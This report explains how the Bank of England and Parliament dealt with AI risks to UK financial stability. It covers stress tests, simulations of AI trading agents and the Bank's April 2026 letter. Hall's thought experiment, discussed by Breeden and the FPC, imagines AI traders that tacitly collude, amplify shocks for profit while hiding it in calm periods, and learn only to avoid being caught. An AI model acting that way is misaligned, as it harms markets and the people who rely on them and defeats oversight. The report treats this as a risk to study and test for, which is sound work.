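# The Bank of England's simulations of AI risks to financial stability

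## The Bank of England, Parliament and the kinds of test involved

In April 2026 the Bank of England, the United Kingdom's central bank, told MPs that it was not taking a "wait and see" approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in finance. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden's letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), signed on 1 April and published on 16 April, described an analysis of scenarios for AI's effects on the economy and markets. It also described work with foreign counterparts to simulate AI trading agents that might all act alike.

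### Who does what

*Financial stability at the Bank of England* (Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, 2024) defines financial stability as resilience, meaning that the system as a whole can absorb a shock and still reliably provide households and businesses with payments, loans, savings and insurance. By this definition, a steep fall in share prices counts as instability only if the fall, or the rush to sell that comes with it, stops banks and markets from providing these services. The paper cites an estimate that a crisis like that of 2008 has a permanent cost of around £24,000 for each person in the UK.

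The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for risks to the UK financial system as a whole and acts on them. It normally has thirteen members, according to the Bank's *Financial Policy Committee* page: the governor and five other Bank officials, five outsiders, the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority, and a Treasury representative who has no vote. The FPC can give the country's two main financial regulators binding directions. It can also make recommendations, which a regulator may decline if it explains its reasons in public. Bush, Hüser and colleagues point out in *Review of the analytical framework supporting financial policy* that the FPC can give directions only on certain measures, which mostly concern bank capital and mortgage lending. Any FPC action on AI traders would therefore probably begin as a recommendation.

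The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is part of the Bank. It supervises around 1,500 banks, building societies, credit unions and insurers, according to the Bank of England's *Financial stability* page, and does not try to prevent every failure. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which is separate from the Bank, is responsible for conduct, consumer protection and the integrity of markets. It also supervises the finances of many firms that the PRA does not cover, including asset managers and hedge funds. Many of the firms with an obvious use for AI traders therefore answer to the FCA rather than the Bank.

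The Treasury, the government's finance ministry, decides which activities are regulated. It also decides which outside suppliers, such as cloud companies, count as "critical third parties", which the financial regulators oversee.

The Treasury Committee is a House of Commons committee, not part of the Treasury. Its members are MPs from several parties, who scrutinise the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA. It takes evidence, questions officials in public and publishes reports with recommendations. It cannot order anyone to carry them out, but it can count on an answer. When the Bank intervened in the government bond market in 2022, the Committee's chair asked for an explanation on 3 October, and Sir Jon Cunliffe (2022), Breeden's predecessor, sent a detailed one two days later. Breeden was likewise answering the Committee, which had recommended that the Bank and the FCA run AI-specific stress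 tests. The Bank was free to agree or to offer something else.

### When sound firms act alike

The FPC was created because supervising firms one at a time had missed risks to the whole system. The UK government, consulting on the committee's tools while the bill to establish it was before Parliament, observed that such risks can emerge even when each firm looks sound. A supervisor of one firm can usually take market prices as given. If the firm sells assets when prices fall, its own risk goes down, which gives the supervisor reason to be satisfied. But if fifty firms hold the same asset and sell it on the same morning, they push the price down further, and each firm's sale worsens the position of the other forty-nine. Bush and colleagues also point out that selling assets or demanding more collateral is a rational way for a firm to protect itself but can amplify the risk to the system.

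Herding, which the Bank also calls correlated behaviour, means that many traders make the same trade at once. Traders can herd without copying one another if they hold similar positions and respond to the same signal in the same way. Behaviour is procyclical when it pushes a market further in the direction it is already moving, as selling does when prices are falling. Herding is not always procyclical, because many traders buying at once after a fall steady the price.

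In September 2022 herding and procyclical selling occurred together in the market for gilts (UK government bonds). Pension schemes had used liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow, to hold more long-term gilts than their own money would buy. Cunliffe gave a simplified example of a fund that had borrowed half the value of its gilts. If such a fund holds £100 of gilts and owes £50, it has a cushion of £50. A 30% fall in gilt prices leaves it with £70 of gilts, the same debt, and a cushion of £20. To restore its old ratio of borrowing without new money, it must sell £30 of gilts in a falling market. After the government's fiscal statement of 23 September, the yield on 30-year gilts, which rises as their price falls, rose by 1.6 percentage points in a few days. Fund managers' reports to the Bank implied forced sales of at least £50 billion, in a part of the market that had recently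 traded £12 billion a day. The Bank began buying gilts on 28 September. Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *Fire sales of safe assets*, attribute roughly half of the total fall in gilt prices to the LDI funds' forced selling.

The problem was a shortage of ready cash in many places at once, which a check on each pension scheme's solvency would not have caught. *Leverage and liquidity backstops*, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, explains that higher interest rates improved the schemes' overall net worth because they reduced the present value of the pensions owed by more than they reduced the value of the assets. The Bank of England also did not directly regulate the LDI funds or their managers. The FPC had looked at a related danger in 2018, when it assessed whether the pension schemes that used derivatives most could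 meet the cash calls from a sudden rise in interest rates of up to one percentage point. The actual rise in 2022 was more than 50% larger than that.

### Four kinds of test

The Treasury Committee asked for stress tests, and Breeden replied with scenario analysis and simulation as well. These methods answer different questions.

Scenario analysis means working out what would follow from several possible futures, without setting a pass mark for firms. Analysts might take one future in which AI raises productivity quickly and another in which the share prices of AI companies collapse, and trace the consequences of each with models, data and judgement. If they have no model for a step, such as how fast investors pull money out of funds, they can use a rule of thumb. They can also work backwards from a given amount of damage to the combination of events that would produce it. The Bank uses the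 term inconsistently. Bush and colleagues treat stress tests as one form of scenario analysis, whereas Breeden's letter uses the term for separate work that will help widen the range of outcomes the stress tests cover.

A stress test measures whether firms or markets would withstand a specified severe shock. In its updated approach to testing banks, the Bank of England (2024) moved its main exercise from every year to every other year. The largest banks all face the same scenario. Each bank estimates the effect on itself, and the Bank makes its own estimates. The Bank then compares each bank's lowest level of capital during the scenario with a "hurdle rate", the level it expects the bank to maintain throughout. The results help the authorities decide how much capital banks must hold. The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* describes the 2025 scenario, which combined a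 break-up of world trade with rising commodity prices, inflation and interest rates. The 2024 approach also allows for exploratory tests of newer risks and lists AI adoption as a possible subject.

Testing banks one at a time captures little of how firms affect one another. The Bank designed its system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES), which firms do not pass or fail, to capture these effects. In the first such exercise, which ran from June 2023 to November 2024, around 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms told the Bank how they would act in the same two-week market shock. Bank staff compared the answers and ran a second round that took account of them. The final report (Bank of England, 2024) described a mismatch that no firm could have seen alone, in which many funds expected to borrow more cash against their gilts but the banks did not intend to lend it.

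An agent-based model can run without any firms taking part. A researcher creates a population of simulated traders, gives each one some holdings and a way of making decisions, and lets them trade. Their orders move the price, they react to the new price, and the cycle repeats over many steps. A crash can emerge from the trading without being written into the model. In economics, an "agent" is any decision-maker, and the simulated traders may be nothing more than a few fixed rules. Bush and colleagues value these models because they can include many different kinds of firm and have behavioural responses built in. But the models take a lot of computing power, and their builders have to justify behavioural assumptions that can be rather ad hoc.

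| Kind of test | What goes in | Who decides how firms or traders act | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Several possible futures, with models, data and judgement | The analysts, by assumption | A range of outcomes |
| Stress test of banks | A common severe scenario and the banks' balance sheets | The banks and the Bank, in their estimates | Each bank's losses and capital, compared with a hurdle rate |
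| System-wide exercise | One shock, put to many kinds of firm over several rounds | The firms, which report what they would do | An account of how the firms' reactions combine and which markets come under strain |
| Agent-based simulation | Simulated traders, their holdings and the market's rules | The simulated traders, at each step | Paths of prices and trades, which the researcher can rerun under other conditions |

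The third column matters most for AI traders. In a system-wide exercise, people answer for their firm, and they probably could not predict what an AI agent would do in a shock it had never met. Firms seem to share this doubt. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the difficulty of interpreting and predicting advanced AI was a key reason why firms had kept it out of their more important decisions. A simulation can put the AI system itself in the trader's place and record what it does. However, the market around it is artificial, so a finding about herding may partly reflect how the researcher built that market.

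### AI agents, language models and trial-and-error traders

Computer programs have traded in financial markets for decades. An ordinary trading algorithm follows instructions that people set in advance, such as selling a large holding in small amounts through the day or buying when one price moves a set distance from another. Some of these programs use machine learning to forecast prices, but people still choose the strategy and allow only a narrow range of actions. An AI agent starts with a goal and takes a series of actions towards it without a human approving each one. It might read the news, query a database, judge that a bond has become risky, sell it, and change its plan when the price moves. The boundary is blurred, since a firm can put fixed limits on an agent or let a conventional algorithm adjust itself. The difference still matters to supervisors, because an inspector can in principle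 read a fixed rule to find the price at which it will sell, but has to observe an agent in many situations to learn the same thing.

Researchers build simulated AI traders in two main ways. One is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The program starts without a trading strategy. It trades in a simulated or historical market, receives a score after each step, typically its profit or loss, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring choices more likely. After many rounds, it has a settled way of turning information such as prices and its own holdings into orders. The quantity the designer sets it to maximise is its objective function. If that quantity is profit alone, the training does not discourage the program from selling into a falling market when selling is profitable.

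The other way is to use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, which can trade without first practising in a market. At each step it receives a prompt containing, for example, recent prices, news, its current portfolio and its instructions, and it reasons over this to produce a decision. Its goal comes largely from the wording of the prompt, while its habits come from its training, which will have included a great deal of good and bad investment advice.

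Reinforcement-learning traders may herd because their designers gave them the same objective and trained them on the same price history. With LLMs, the more likely cause is that many firms use the same few models, which interpret the same headline similarly. The two types overlap somewhat, because developers also use reinforcement learning to train LLMs, though usually for tasks other than trading.

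The appropriate remedy would also depend on how the agent is built. In her letter, Breeden raises the possibility of designing agents' objective functions to take account of public policy aims. For a reinforcement-learning trader, that could mean subtracting a penalty from its score whenever its orders move the price sharply. An LLM trader typically has no such score while it trades, so the nearest equivalent would be an instruction in the prompt or a change that the model's supplier makes in training. In either case, a firm might have little reason to act voluntarily, since it would bear the cost of the restraint and other firms would share the benefit. The FPC identified a problem of this kind in March 2026, when it judged that firms' private incentives to deploy AI agents might not properly reflect harm to others, such as markets becoming more prone to sharp movements.

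## How the dispute arose, 2024 to January 2026

Nearly two years before Breeden's letter, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the FPC, gave a speech at the University of Exeter explaining how AI traders might deepen a crash. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), delivered on 7 May, also proposed new kinds of stress test. Hall, who had become a trader in the mid-1990s, called the speech a thought experiment and said the views were his own. He stressed that he was describing a possible future rather than anything he saw in the market.

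### Hall's two imaginary traders

Hall's subject was deep neural networks, the technology behind LLMs. These networks turn inputs into outputs through many layers of connections, and training adjusts the strength of each connection. When a network has billions of connections, nobody can work out what it will do by inspecting it.

A network may fail at its task. In 2014 researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and a network labelled the result a gibbon with very high confidence. Hall asked whether a tiny change in prices could likewise flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell". A human supervisor would struggle to tell whether the network had made an error or found a real pattern. A network may also do what its designers asked, but they may have asked for the wrong thing. Trading firms ask for returns, while the public needs a market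 that is stable as well as efficient.

To show how either fault could spread through a market, Hall imagined two trading algorithms. One, called Val, estimates what an asset is worth, then buys below that value and sells above it. Val has been trained on all past prices and all machine-readable economic data, and its managers have set limits on its risk and losses. In his scenario, Val outperforms human traders during a long calm, so investors move their money to it and similar algorithms, and the humans leave. Hall had seen this happen in one part of the market. Early in his career he raced other traders to respond to US employment figures, a race people can no longer expect to win against machines.

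At this stage the market looks healthier, because prices reflect information faster. But as more money follows one strategy, Hall argued, funds need to borrow more to keep up their returns. When conditions change in ways the algorithms cannot adjust to, the borrowing magnifies the damage. He cited as a precedent Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel prize winners. It prospered for about four years, then almost collapsed after the Asian and Russian financial crises of 1997 and 1998, and the US Federal Reserve coordinated a rescue.

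The argument depends on the algorithms becoming alike, which Hall admitted was not certain. Algorithms with different data, settings and time horizons might be as varied as the people they replaced, and he thought AI could well increase variety at first. He expected convergence later. In his view, human traders differ partly because none can take in everything and each attends to something different. Once algorithms could absorb all the readable data and the industry had settled on the best design, nobody would have a financial reason to back an alternative. Hall described this as his intuition and offered no data for it.

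The other algorithm, Flo, predicts what other traders will do. If an asset is already cheap but Flo predicts more selling, it sells too, which pushes the price further below the asset's value. Flo trains alongside other learning algorithms, and it might learn that tacit cooperation with them is more profitable than competition. It might also learn that profits are largest in turmoil, which would give it an incentive to amplify any shock, and its behaviour on ordinary days might not reveal this.

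The two cases call for different remedies. Human traders are already tempted to behave as Flo does, and the FCA deals with this through its rules against market abuse. Hall was cautiously optimistic that firms could train an algorithm to follow those rules, much as the AI company Anthropic had trained a language model to respect a written "constitution". Firms would still have to check that the algorithm had learned to comply and not merely to avoid being caught. Val could cause harm without any firm breaking a rule. Hall wanted each firm to set loss limits and have a kill switch, which stops a system. But he warned that similar loss limits can make firms sell at the same time, as high-frequency traders have done in "flash crashes", when prices plunge within minutes. He therefore concluded that the FPC would have to monitor the whole system, partly through system-wide stress tests.

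He proposed three changes to stress testing:

- Testers should search actively for the conditions in which an algorithm misbehaves, because a neural network may not respond smoothly. An algorithm that copes with a 10% fall in prices and a 20% fall might still do something strange at 13%.
- Tests should reveal how the algorithm reacts to events, including any hidden tendency to amplify shocks, as well as whether the firm stays solvent.
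- Testing should continue after the algorithm goes into use, because further learning, or contact with other algorithms, can change its behaviour.

### Breeden in Hong Kong

The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability made a similar case at a conference in Hong Kong on 31 October. In *Engaging with the machine*, Breeden (2024) said that AI trading models might learn to profit from amplifying a shock or from colluding with one another. However, she traced the risk of herding to the supply of AI, which a few companies are likely to dominate because the most powerful models cost so much to build. If many market participants use the same models to trade, they may end up holding the same positions. If they have borrowed to buy those positions, a loss could set off forced selling like that in the gilt market two years earlier.

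Breeden had some evidence of concentration among AI suppliers. In a 2024 survey of nearly 120 financial firms by the Bank and the FCA, the three largest suppliers accounted for 44% of the firms' third-party AI models, up from 18% in 2022. But those figures cover models for every purpose, including customer service and fraud detection. Only 11% of the firms used AI in algorithmic trading, and another 9% planned to within three years.

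She was more tentative than Hall about testing. She said the Bank "could perhaps" use stress tests to learn how the trading models of banks and other firms might interact, find elements of the models' objective functions that could lead them to amplify shocks, and decide where to intervene. She gave no timetable. She also did not think the Bank needed to change its "technology-agnostic" rules yet, which set the same requirements whatever technology a firm uses.

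Even so, Breeden said the authorities should prepare early, because experience in other industries had shown that a technology's risks are hard to deal with once its use has reached a systemic scale. She did not want a lack of policies to force them to choose between tolerating a threat to financial stability and blocking a useful innovation.

### The FPC's four channels

The FPC as a whole set out its position on 9 April 2025 in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). The paper identified four channels through which AI could threaten the financial system.

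| Channel | How the damage could spread |
|---|---|
| Banks' and insurers' main decisions | Many firms rely on models with the same flaw, misjudge the same risks, and cut lending when the losses appear |
| Financial markets | AI-driven traders hold similar positions and act alike under stress, which makes funding scarcer or dearer for businesses |
| Suppliers of AI services | A failure at one of a few large suppliers stops many firms from providing services such as urgent payments |
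| Cyber-attacks | AI makes attackers more capable, and firms' own AI systems give them new weaknesses to exploit |

The FPC also noted an indirect effect: if AI undermines established businesses elsewhere in the economy, their lenders may suffer losses.

On markets, the FPC combined Hall's explanation with Breeden's. Traders might hold similar positions because they buy the same models or data, or because their separate designs converge. In a shock, those trading with borrowed money might then have to sell at the same time. Advanced models might also learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to bring them about. The committee also said that better use of data could leave fewer borrowers exposed to a sudden price move, and that investment managers could use AI to give clients more varied portfolios, so fewer would hold the same assets.

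Bank staff had also asked high-frequency traders and hedge funds how they were using AI. These firms mostly built their own models, which weakens the argument about shared suppliers, at least for them. No single technique was outperforming the rest across a range of tasks, so the pressure to converge that Hall described had not yet appeared. Firms were experimenting with neural networks that could trade with minimal human involvement, but many markets lacked enough good data to train them. Firms that used such techniques in live trading largely kept them within fixed rules and under human supervision.

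It is less clear how much autonomy firms were giving AI in general. Breeden had said that 55% of AI uses in the 2024 survey involved some automated decision-making, and that about half of those were completely automatic. The FPC repeated the 55% figure but described only 2% of uses as fully autonomous. The two statements presumably use different definitions.

The FPC chose to monitor AI risks for the time being, using the survey, reports from supervisors and market contacts, and a new AI Consortium of outside experts and firms. It said it might later gather information from system-wide exercises on AI and tests of firms' resilience to AI-enabled threats, "depending on how the risk environment evolves". After three public statements in eleven months, the Bank had described what an AI stress test might look for but had not committed to running one.

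### The industry's answer to Hall

The Treasury Committee had opened its inquiry on 3 February 2025 (Treasury Committee, *AI in financial services*, 2025). Its chair, Meg Hillier, later wrote in City AM that MPs wanted to know who was using AI, for what, and what safeguards already existed (*Financial services are not prepared for AI risks*). The industry's written evidence began with the benefits of AI. UK Finance (2025), a trade body for more than 300 firms, listed better risk management and fraud prevention among them.

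MPs put Hall's warning to the industry on 7 May 2025, in the first session of the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Jana Mackintosh of UK Finance said that, as far as she knew, nobody in the UK was using AI traders in place of people. Amandeep Luther of AFME, an association of large banks in European markets, said that firms had used machine learning in algorithmic trading for at least a decade, but that they used it to analyse data before a trade and the decision to trade still followed predictable rules.

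When the MP Lola McEvoy asked whether existing regulation could stop AI traders from amplifying shocks, Luther replied that it could. MiFID II, a set of European market rules, requires firms to test trading algorithms before use, monitor them live and be able to switch them off. Exchanges also have circuit breakers, which halt trading in a security when its price moves too far too quickly, to give traders time to absorb the news. These controls apply whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

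Luther's answer is more persuasive for malfunctions at a single firm than for a market full of Vals. Pre-launch tests and kill switches should catch many malfunctions, but they offer less protection when each algorithm does what its owner intended and the trouble comes from the algorithms' similarity. If many firms switched off their algorithms at once, the market could lose its buyers as well as its sellers.

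He also responded to the worry about common models, saying that two firms could use the same model with their own data and for different purposes, and would get different results. This should hold for much of what banks do with AI, but it is less reassuring where many traders use a model for the same job and give it the same public prices and news. Luther called concentration an area of concern and said that the industry did not want to "sleepwalk" into affecting financial stability.

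### Hall and the regulators before MPs

Hall gave evidence to the Treasury Committee on 15 October 2025, alongside Tom Mutton of the Bank and two FCA officials, Jessica Rusu and David Geale. The transcript, *Oral evidence* (2025), shows how far he still held to the views in his speech. Asked about autonomous AI trading, he said that cutting-edge technology would probably arrive fastest in quantitative and high-frequency market making, where computers continually offer to buy and sell. He added that this was already happening, though it was "very early days".

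Hall again distinguished the danger of a model succeeding from that of a hidden flaw. A flaw was mainly the responsibility of the model's managers, who could examine it and install an off switch. Success could shift the market very quickly towards one dominant kind of model, and a shock might then make all its users leave at the same time. To anticipate this, the Bank would have to track how varied the whole market was, which he called hard but essential.

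Hall took another example from the 2008 crisis. Chris Coghlan, an MP who had audited models of mortgage-backed investments in New York in 2007, recalled that he had not understood them and thought hardly anyone at the bank had either. Hall explained that the products earned high credit ratings on the assumption that mortgages in different places would not go bad together. That assumption failed when borrowers across the US got into difficulty at the same time, and the firms that lost most were those that had not realised how much depended on it. An AI model might contain a similar assumption that does no harm until a crisis. Hall suggested using AI to search for such weak points, as he had in Exeter.

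John Grady then asked whether the Bank had done any contingency planning for an AI-driven market crash. Hall replied that the Bank had run a system-wide exercise that was not about AI, and that it could "definitely" use an AI-driven scenario in a future one. He named no existing plan. Earlier in the session he had said that stress tests "may start to" include AI scenarios. He also told MPs that the FPC did not consider the AI already in use a systemic risk and had therefore made no recommendations about it.

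Coghlan wondered whether any of this could help, since the authorities could only watch if efficient markets were going to adopt these systems anyway. Coghlan suggested that a crash that left lending intact might even do some good in the long run. Hall answered that the FPC aimed for resilience, and that UK households, companies and banks were in fairly good shape, so a market shock need not become a disaster like 2008. In the near future, he was more concerned that the high share prices of AI companies could fall sharply if their revenues disappointed investors.

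### The case for technology-neutral rules

The regulators first defended their approach by pointing to how quickly the technology was changing. Hall argued that rules about results give firms fixed expectations as technology changes, whereas rules about a particular technology soon go out of date. Rusu gave the example of lending. She suggested that some jurisdictions had treated credit decisions as a high-risk use of AI, but that the FCA had since seen many cases in which customers did better because a lender used it. A regulator that had banned the practice early would now be rewriting its rule.

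Geale put more weight on accountability. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, named executives answer for what happens in their part of a firm, and he told MPs that "I did not understand it" is not a defence. The FCA had already taken enforcement action against a firm in the high-cost, short-term credit market that did not adequately understand its own algorithm. He believed firms were adopting AI cautiously because of this personal responsibility. But he knew of no case in which the FCA had told a firm that its management was not capable of handling the risks of its AI.

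Mutton, speaking for the Bank, said that supervisors have never been able to check every position in a trading book. Instead, they examine the firm's controls and hold its managers responsible, and the Bank was working out how to apply that method to AI. He said the Bank could not focus only on preventing and detecting errors and would also have to deal with "the impact of situations when they occur". This was the Bank's usual approach to computer failures, which is to assume that some will happen and focus on how quickly firms can recover, but out of context the remark could sound like a plan to wait for trouble.

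None of the four treated neutrality as permanent. Hall said that being technology-agnostic did not mean being "technology blind", and that the FPC would consider a change if AI created something specific that required one. The FCA was helping firms try out AI products, and more than 132 had applied to one of its schemes. But the schemes take firms one by one, and Rusu's main example was a customer chatbot, so the schemes are of little use for learning how rival trading systems would behave together.

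Early in the session, Hillier accepted that the Bank and the FCA were monitoring AI, but asked the witnesses whether they knew what they were looking for or were "waiting for something to go wrong before you act".

### The charge of "wait and see"

The Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* on 20 January 2026. The law firm HFW's *AI in financial services* summarises its central charge as being that the regulators' "wait-and-see" approach to AI was exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The charge therefore applied to the FCA as well as the Bank, and covered unfair treatment of customers as well as market crashes. Breeden rejected the "wait-and-see" label on the Bank's behalf in April.

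Two of the report's main recommendations concerned the Bank. The Committee called on the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. According to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*, the tests were meant to help firms prepare for market shocks caused by automated systems. Hall and Breeden had mainly wanted to find out how the AI systems themselves would behave. A test of how a firm would respond to an AI-driven crash might not show whether the firm's own algorithm would help to cause one.

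The other recommendation was that the Treasury designate major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties. The Bank and the FCA advise the Treasury on these designations. The FPC had asked for a critical third parties regime in 2021, and Mutton told the Treasury Committee it had been in place since 2024. In October 2025 Geale said nobody yet knew which companies the regime would cover. Hall told the same hearing that the three largest suppliers provided almost 75% of the cloud services in the Bank and FCA survey.

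The Committee's case is strongest on herding, where the regulators' own reasoning supports it. The FCA can supervise a lender's AI by its results, using complaints and prices to see whether it is treating people badly, and can make the firm put things right. Herding gives no such warning, because every firm may look sound until they all sell at once. Breeden had said that such risks are hard to reverse once a technology has spread, and Hall had said that the spread could be very fast. A stress test would not have required the regulators to abandon neutral rules or forbid any use of AI, so their objections to writing rules too early did not apply to testing. Hall had proposed such testing 20 months before the report appeared.

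The best reply is that there was little to test, because most trading firms were still using AI under human control. According to Hall, a system-wide exercise would become useful once the authorities could construct a plausible scenario. If the Bank had asked firms in 2025 how their autonomous traders would behave in a crash, many would have had to guess about systems they did not own. HFW also judged the Committee's charge partly at odds with the thinking of other industry bodies. But a simulation depends less on firms having autonomous traders, because researchers can build the traders themselves.

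## The Bank's letter of April 2026 and the replies to it

The Bank mentioned simulated traders in its reply to the Treasury Committee, a seven-page letter from Breeden to Hillier. The letter covers the use of AI inside finance, the risks from AI investment in the wider economy, and the two recommendations that concerned the Bank. Breeden signed it on 1 April, ten weeks after the January report. It became public on 16 April, when the Committee released a special report of responses to its inquiry.

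### The evidence against "wait and see"

Breeden disputes the "wait and see" label in her second paragraph and again in her conclusion, and she spends much of the letter in between listing work done since 2022. That year the Bank and the FCA issued a discussion paper on how existing rules applied to AI, and many respondents saw no regulatory barrier to adopting AI safely. In 2023 the Bank issued principles for how banks should manage the risks of their models. The principles apply to any technology, but the Bank deliberately included points relevant to AI. The PRA had also made AI one of its supervisory priorities for 2026, so its supervisors would raise it with firms.

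Much of the rest consists of surveys and meetings. The fourth edition of the Bank's regular survey of AI use was due in 2026. The Bank had held three roundtables with banks and insurers late in 2025, and the PRA had held two sessions with chief risk officers from some of the largest firms it supervises. Bank staff had also been meeting market participants that the Bank does not regulate. The AI Consortium was working on dependence on a few model suppliers, AI's spread into areas such as trading and credit decisions, the difficulty of explaining what generative AI produces, and the ways AI might speed up contagion in markets. Breeden said that the Consortium would publish a report during 2026.

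Only one finished piece of work came close to a test. A taskforce under a group that the Bank co-chairs with the industry had published two severe but plausible scenarios of cyber-attacks using new AI tools, for firms to use in their own exercises. Breeden cites no completed test on trading.

If "wait and see" means doing nothing, the list rebuts the Committee's charge. But Hillier's worry in October was that the regulators would act too late, which could happen even after years of close study. Breeden says the Bank will monitor adoption and "will not hesitate to act when justified", but she does not describe the evidence that would justify action. She also points out that the industry had welcomed the PRA's flexible approach, citing the roundtables. The people at those roundtables came from regulated firms, which have their own reasons to like flexible rules.

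On the same day, Breeden and Sam Woods, then head of the PRA, signed a reply to the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, and two other cabinet ministers. The ministers had written to the Bank on 28 January, eight days after the Committee's report, asking for a plan for enabling safe AI innovation and an annual account of how regulation had helped AI-driven growth. Breeden and Woods (2026) cited much of the same work as the letter to Hillier, but as support for innovation, including the discussion paper, the model principles, the survey, the Consortium and the roundtables. Some sentences in the two letters differ by a word or two. For example, the Bank told Hillier that AI would be a topic of "exploration and scrutiny" in the PRA's conversations with firms, but mentioned only "exploration" to the ministers. It also told the ministers that most roundtable participants saw no need yet for detailed AI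 rules.

Nothing about this is improper, since a roundtable can serve both purposes and the Bank's statutory objectives include growth as well as stability. But it makes the list weaker evidence of vigilance, because the Bank could present most of the same items to ministers as help for AI adoption. The FPC's analysis, the scenario work and the simulations are better evidence, and none of them appears in the letter to ministers.

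### The wording on stress tests

In reply to the call for AI-specific stress tests, Breeden agrees that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable tools, and refers MPs to the FPC's 2025 paper, her own Hong Kong speech and Hall's evidence. She does not say whether the Bank will run an AI-specific stress test, but instead describes three pieces of work.

| Work | How far along | Stated purpose |
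|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis of AI's effects on the economy and the main financial markets | The Bank "is undertaking" it | To guide the Bank's thinking, and to help its stress tests cover a wide range of AI outcomes |
| AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests of the financial sector | The Bank is "working to incorporate" them | None given |
| Simulation of AI agents that trade | The Bank is "pursuing work on simulation methods" with foreign counterparts | To understand when agents might herd and amplify stress; the work "could also explore" remedies |

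The wording of the Bank's commitments weakens from the top of the table to the bottom. At the top, the Bank says it "is undertaking" analysis. Its firmest promise on testing is that this analysis "will help ensure" that its stress tests, including system-wide exercises, cover a wide range of AI outcomes. This does not commit the Bank to any particular test. It could keep the promise by adding a fall in AI share prices to its ordinary test of banks, without asking any firm how its own AI would behave.

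"Working to incorporate" implies that the cyber and operational tests did not yet include AI scenarios, or not all the ones the Bank wanted. For the trading agents, the Bank was pursuing work on methods, so in April it may still have been deciding how to build a simulation. The only remedy Breeden names is to design agents' objective functions with public policy in mind, and the word "could" does not commit the Bank to examining it.

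Breeden gives no date for any of this, although she says the survey, the Consortium's report and a second set of roundtables were all due in 2026. She does not commit to publishing results, name the foreign counterparts or any firm that would take part, or mention a pass mark. The lack of a pass mark matters less than the other two omissions, dates and publication, because the Bank's system-wide exercise had none either. Without dates and published results, the Committee cannot easily tell whether the Bank is late or judge the work when it is finished.

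She also answers only for the Bank, though the Committee had addressed its recommendation to the FCA as well.

News reports made the Bank's plans sound more definite. The Singapore broadcaster CNA reported that the Bank "is testing" AI's risks to the financial system through scenario analysis and simulations, and that the testing would focus on herding. "Testing" is acceptable shorthand for the whole programme, but herding comes up only in connection with the simulations, while the scenario analysis covers the economy and the main markets. Breeden uses "testing" only for the Bank's stress tests and for the cyber and operational tests.

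Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* reported that the Bank had confirmed "plans to test the use of AI agents" in trading markets. This understates the work's progress, since it had already begun, and overstates its realism, since a reader could picture real agents on a live exchange. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* opened by saying the Bank was "conducting tests" but then quoted most of the relevant passage, so its readers could see how tentative the wording was.

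### Accepted, declined or replaced

Breeden presents her answer as agreement. On the Bank's reading, AI belongs in the stress tests it already runs, and herding among AI agents is a subject for simulation. There are good reasons for this. A slump in AI shares would hit a bank alongside losses on loans to technology companies and falls in other assets, and an ordinary stress test is designed to add up such losses. Breeden notes that companies were increasingly borrowing to pay for AI infrastructure, which would make a fall in AI-related prices more dangerous. As for trading agents, the FPC had just concluded that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the system.

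The Committee's stated aim, however, was to get firms ready, and firms prepare partly by going through an exercise. An exercise makes a firm work out who would switch off which system, what it would sell and where it would find cash. Analysis done inside the Bank gives firms none of that practice. A simulation might show that a certain kind of agent herds, but a bank or fund would not learn from it whether its own agents do. Of the three pieces of work, only the cyber and operational tests clearly involve firms, and these concern attacks and breakdowns, not the market shocks the Committee had asked about.

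In the letter, the Bank therefore accepts the argument for testing but offers other work in place of an AI-specific stress test. Its promise about system-wide exercises leaves room for an AI scenario in a future one, but the Bank could do everything Breeden describes without ever running an AI-specific stress test.

Hillier reacted similarly. CNA reported that she was pleased the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent". However, she was perplexed by the Treasury's "apparent inertia".

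### The FCA, the Treasury and Mythos

Gerace (2026), in *UK financial regulators reject AI 'wait-and-see' criticism from lawmakers*, reported that the FCA and the Bank both rejected the Committee's criticism. Wiles (2026), in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, reported that the Treasury also objected, but in more general terms. The Treasury said that it supported safe adoption, not adoption at any cost, and that it believed in managing risks proactively. It also disputed that the regulatory framework was ineffective.

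The FCA argued that it had deliberately avoided traditional rules and guidance because AI was changing finance so fundamentally and so fast. However, Computer Weekly reported that the FCA would share examples of good practice with firms, in line with the Committee's call for clearer guidance on how existing rules apply to AI.

Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a blog on financial regulation, summarised the FCA's response at more length. The FCA pointed to its Supercharged Sandbox, in which firms can try out AI with real-world data and borrowed computing power, and to the Mills Review, which will examine how AI will affect retail finance into the 2030s and beyond. It was also looking for ways to help protect the country against AI-enabled cyber-attacks. The summary does not mention a stress test of AI traders. If the full response does not either, then none of the replies covered such a test for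 the hedge funds and asset managers that the FCA supervises.

After Breeden signed her letter, and in the week before MPs published it, the AI company Anthropic launched a model called Mythos. Experts said its skill with computer code could offer new ways to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said that Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to CNA. PYMNTS reported that by 12 April officials from the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury were in urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre and leading financial institutions. On the day the letter was published, Anthropic was reportedly ready to offer the model to British banks.

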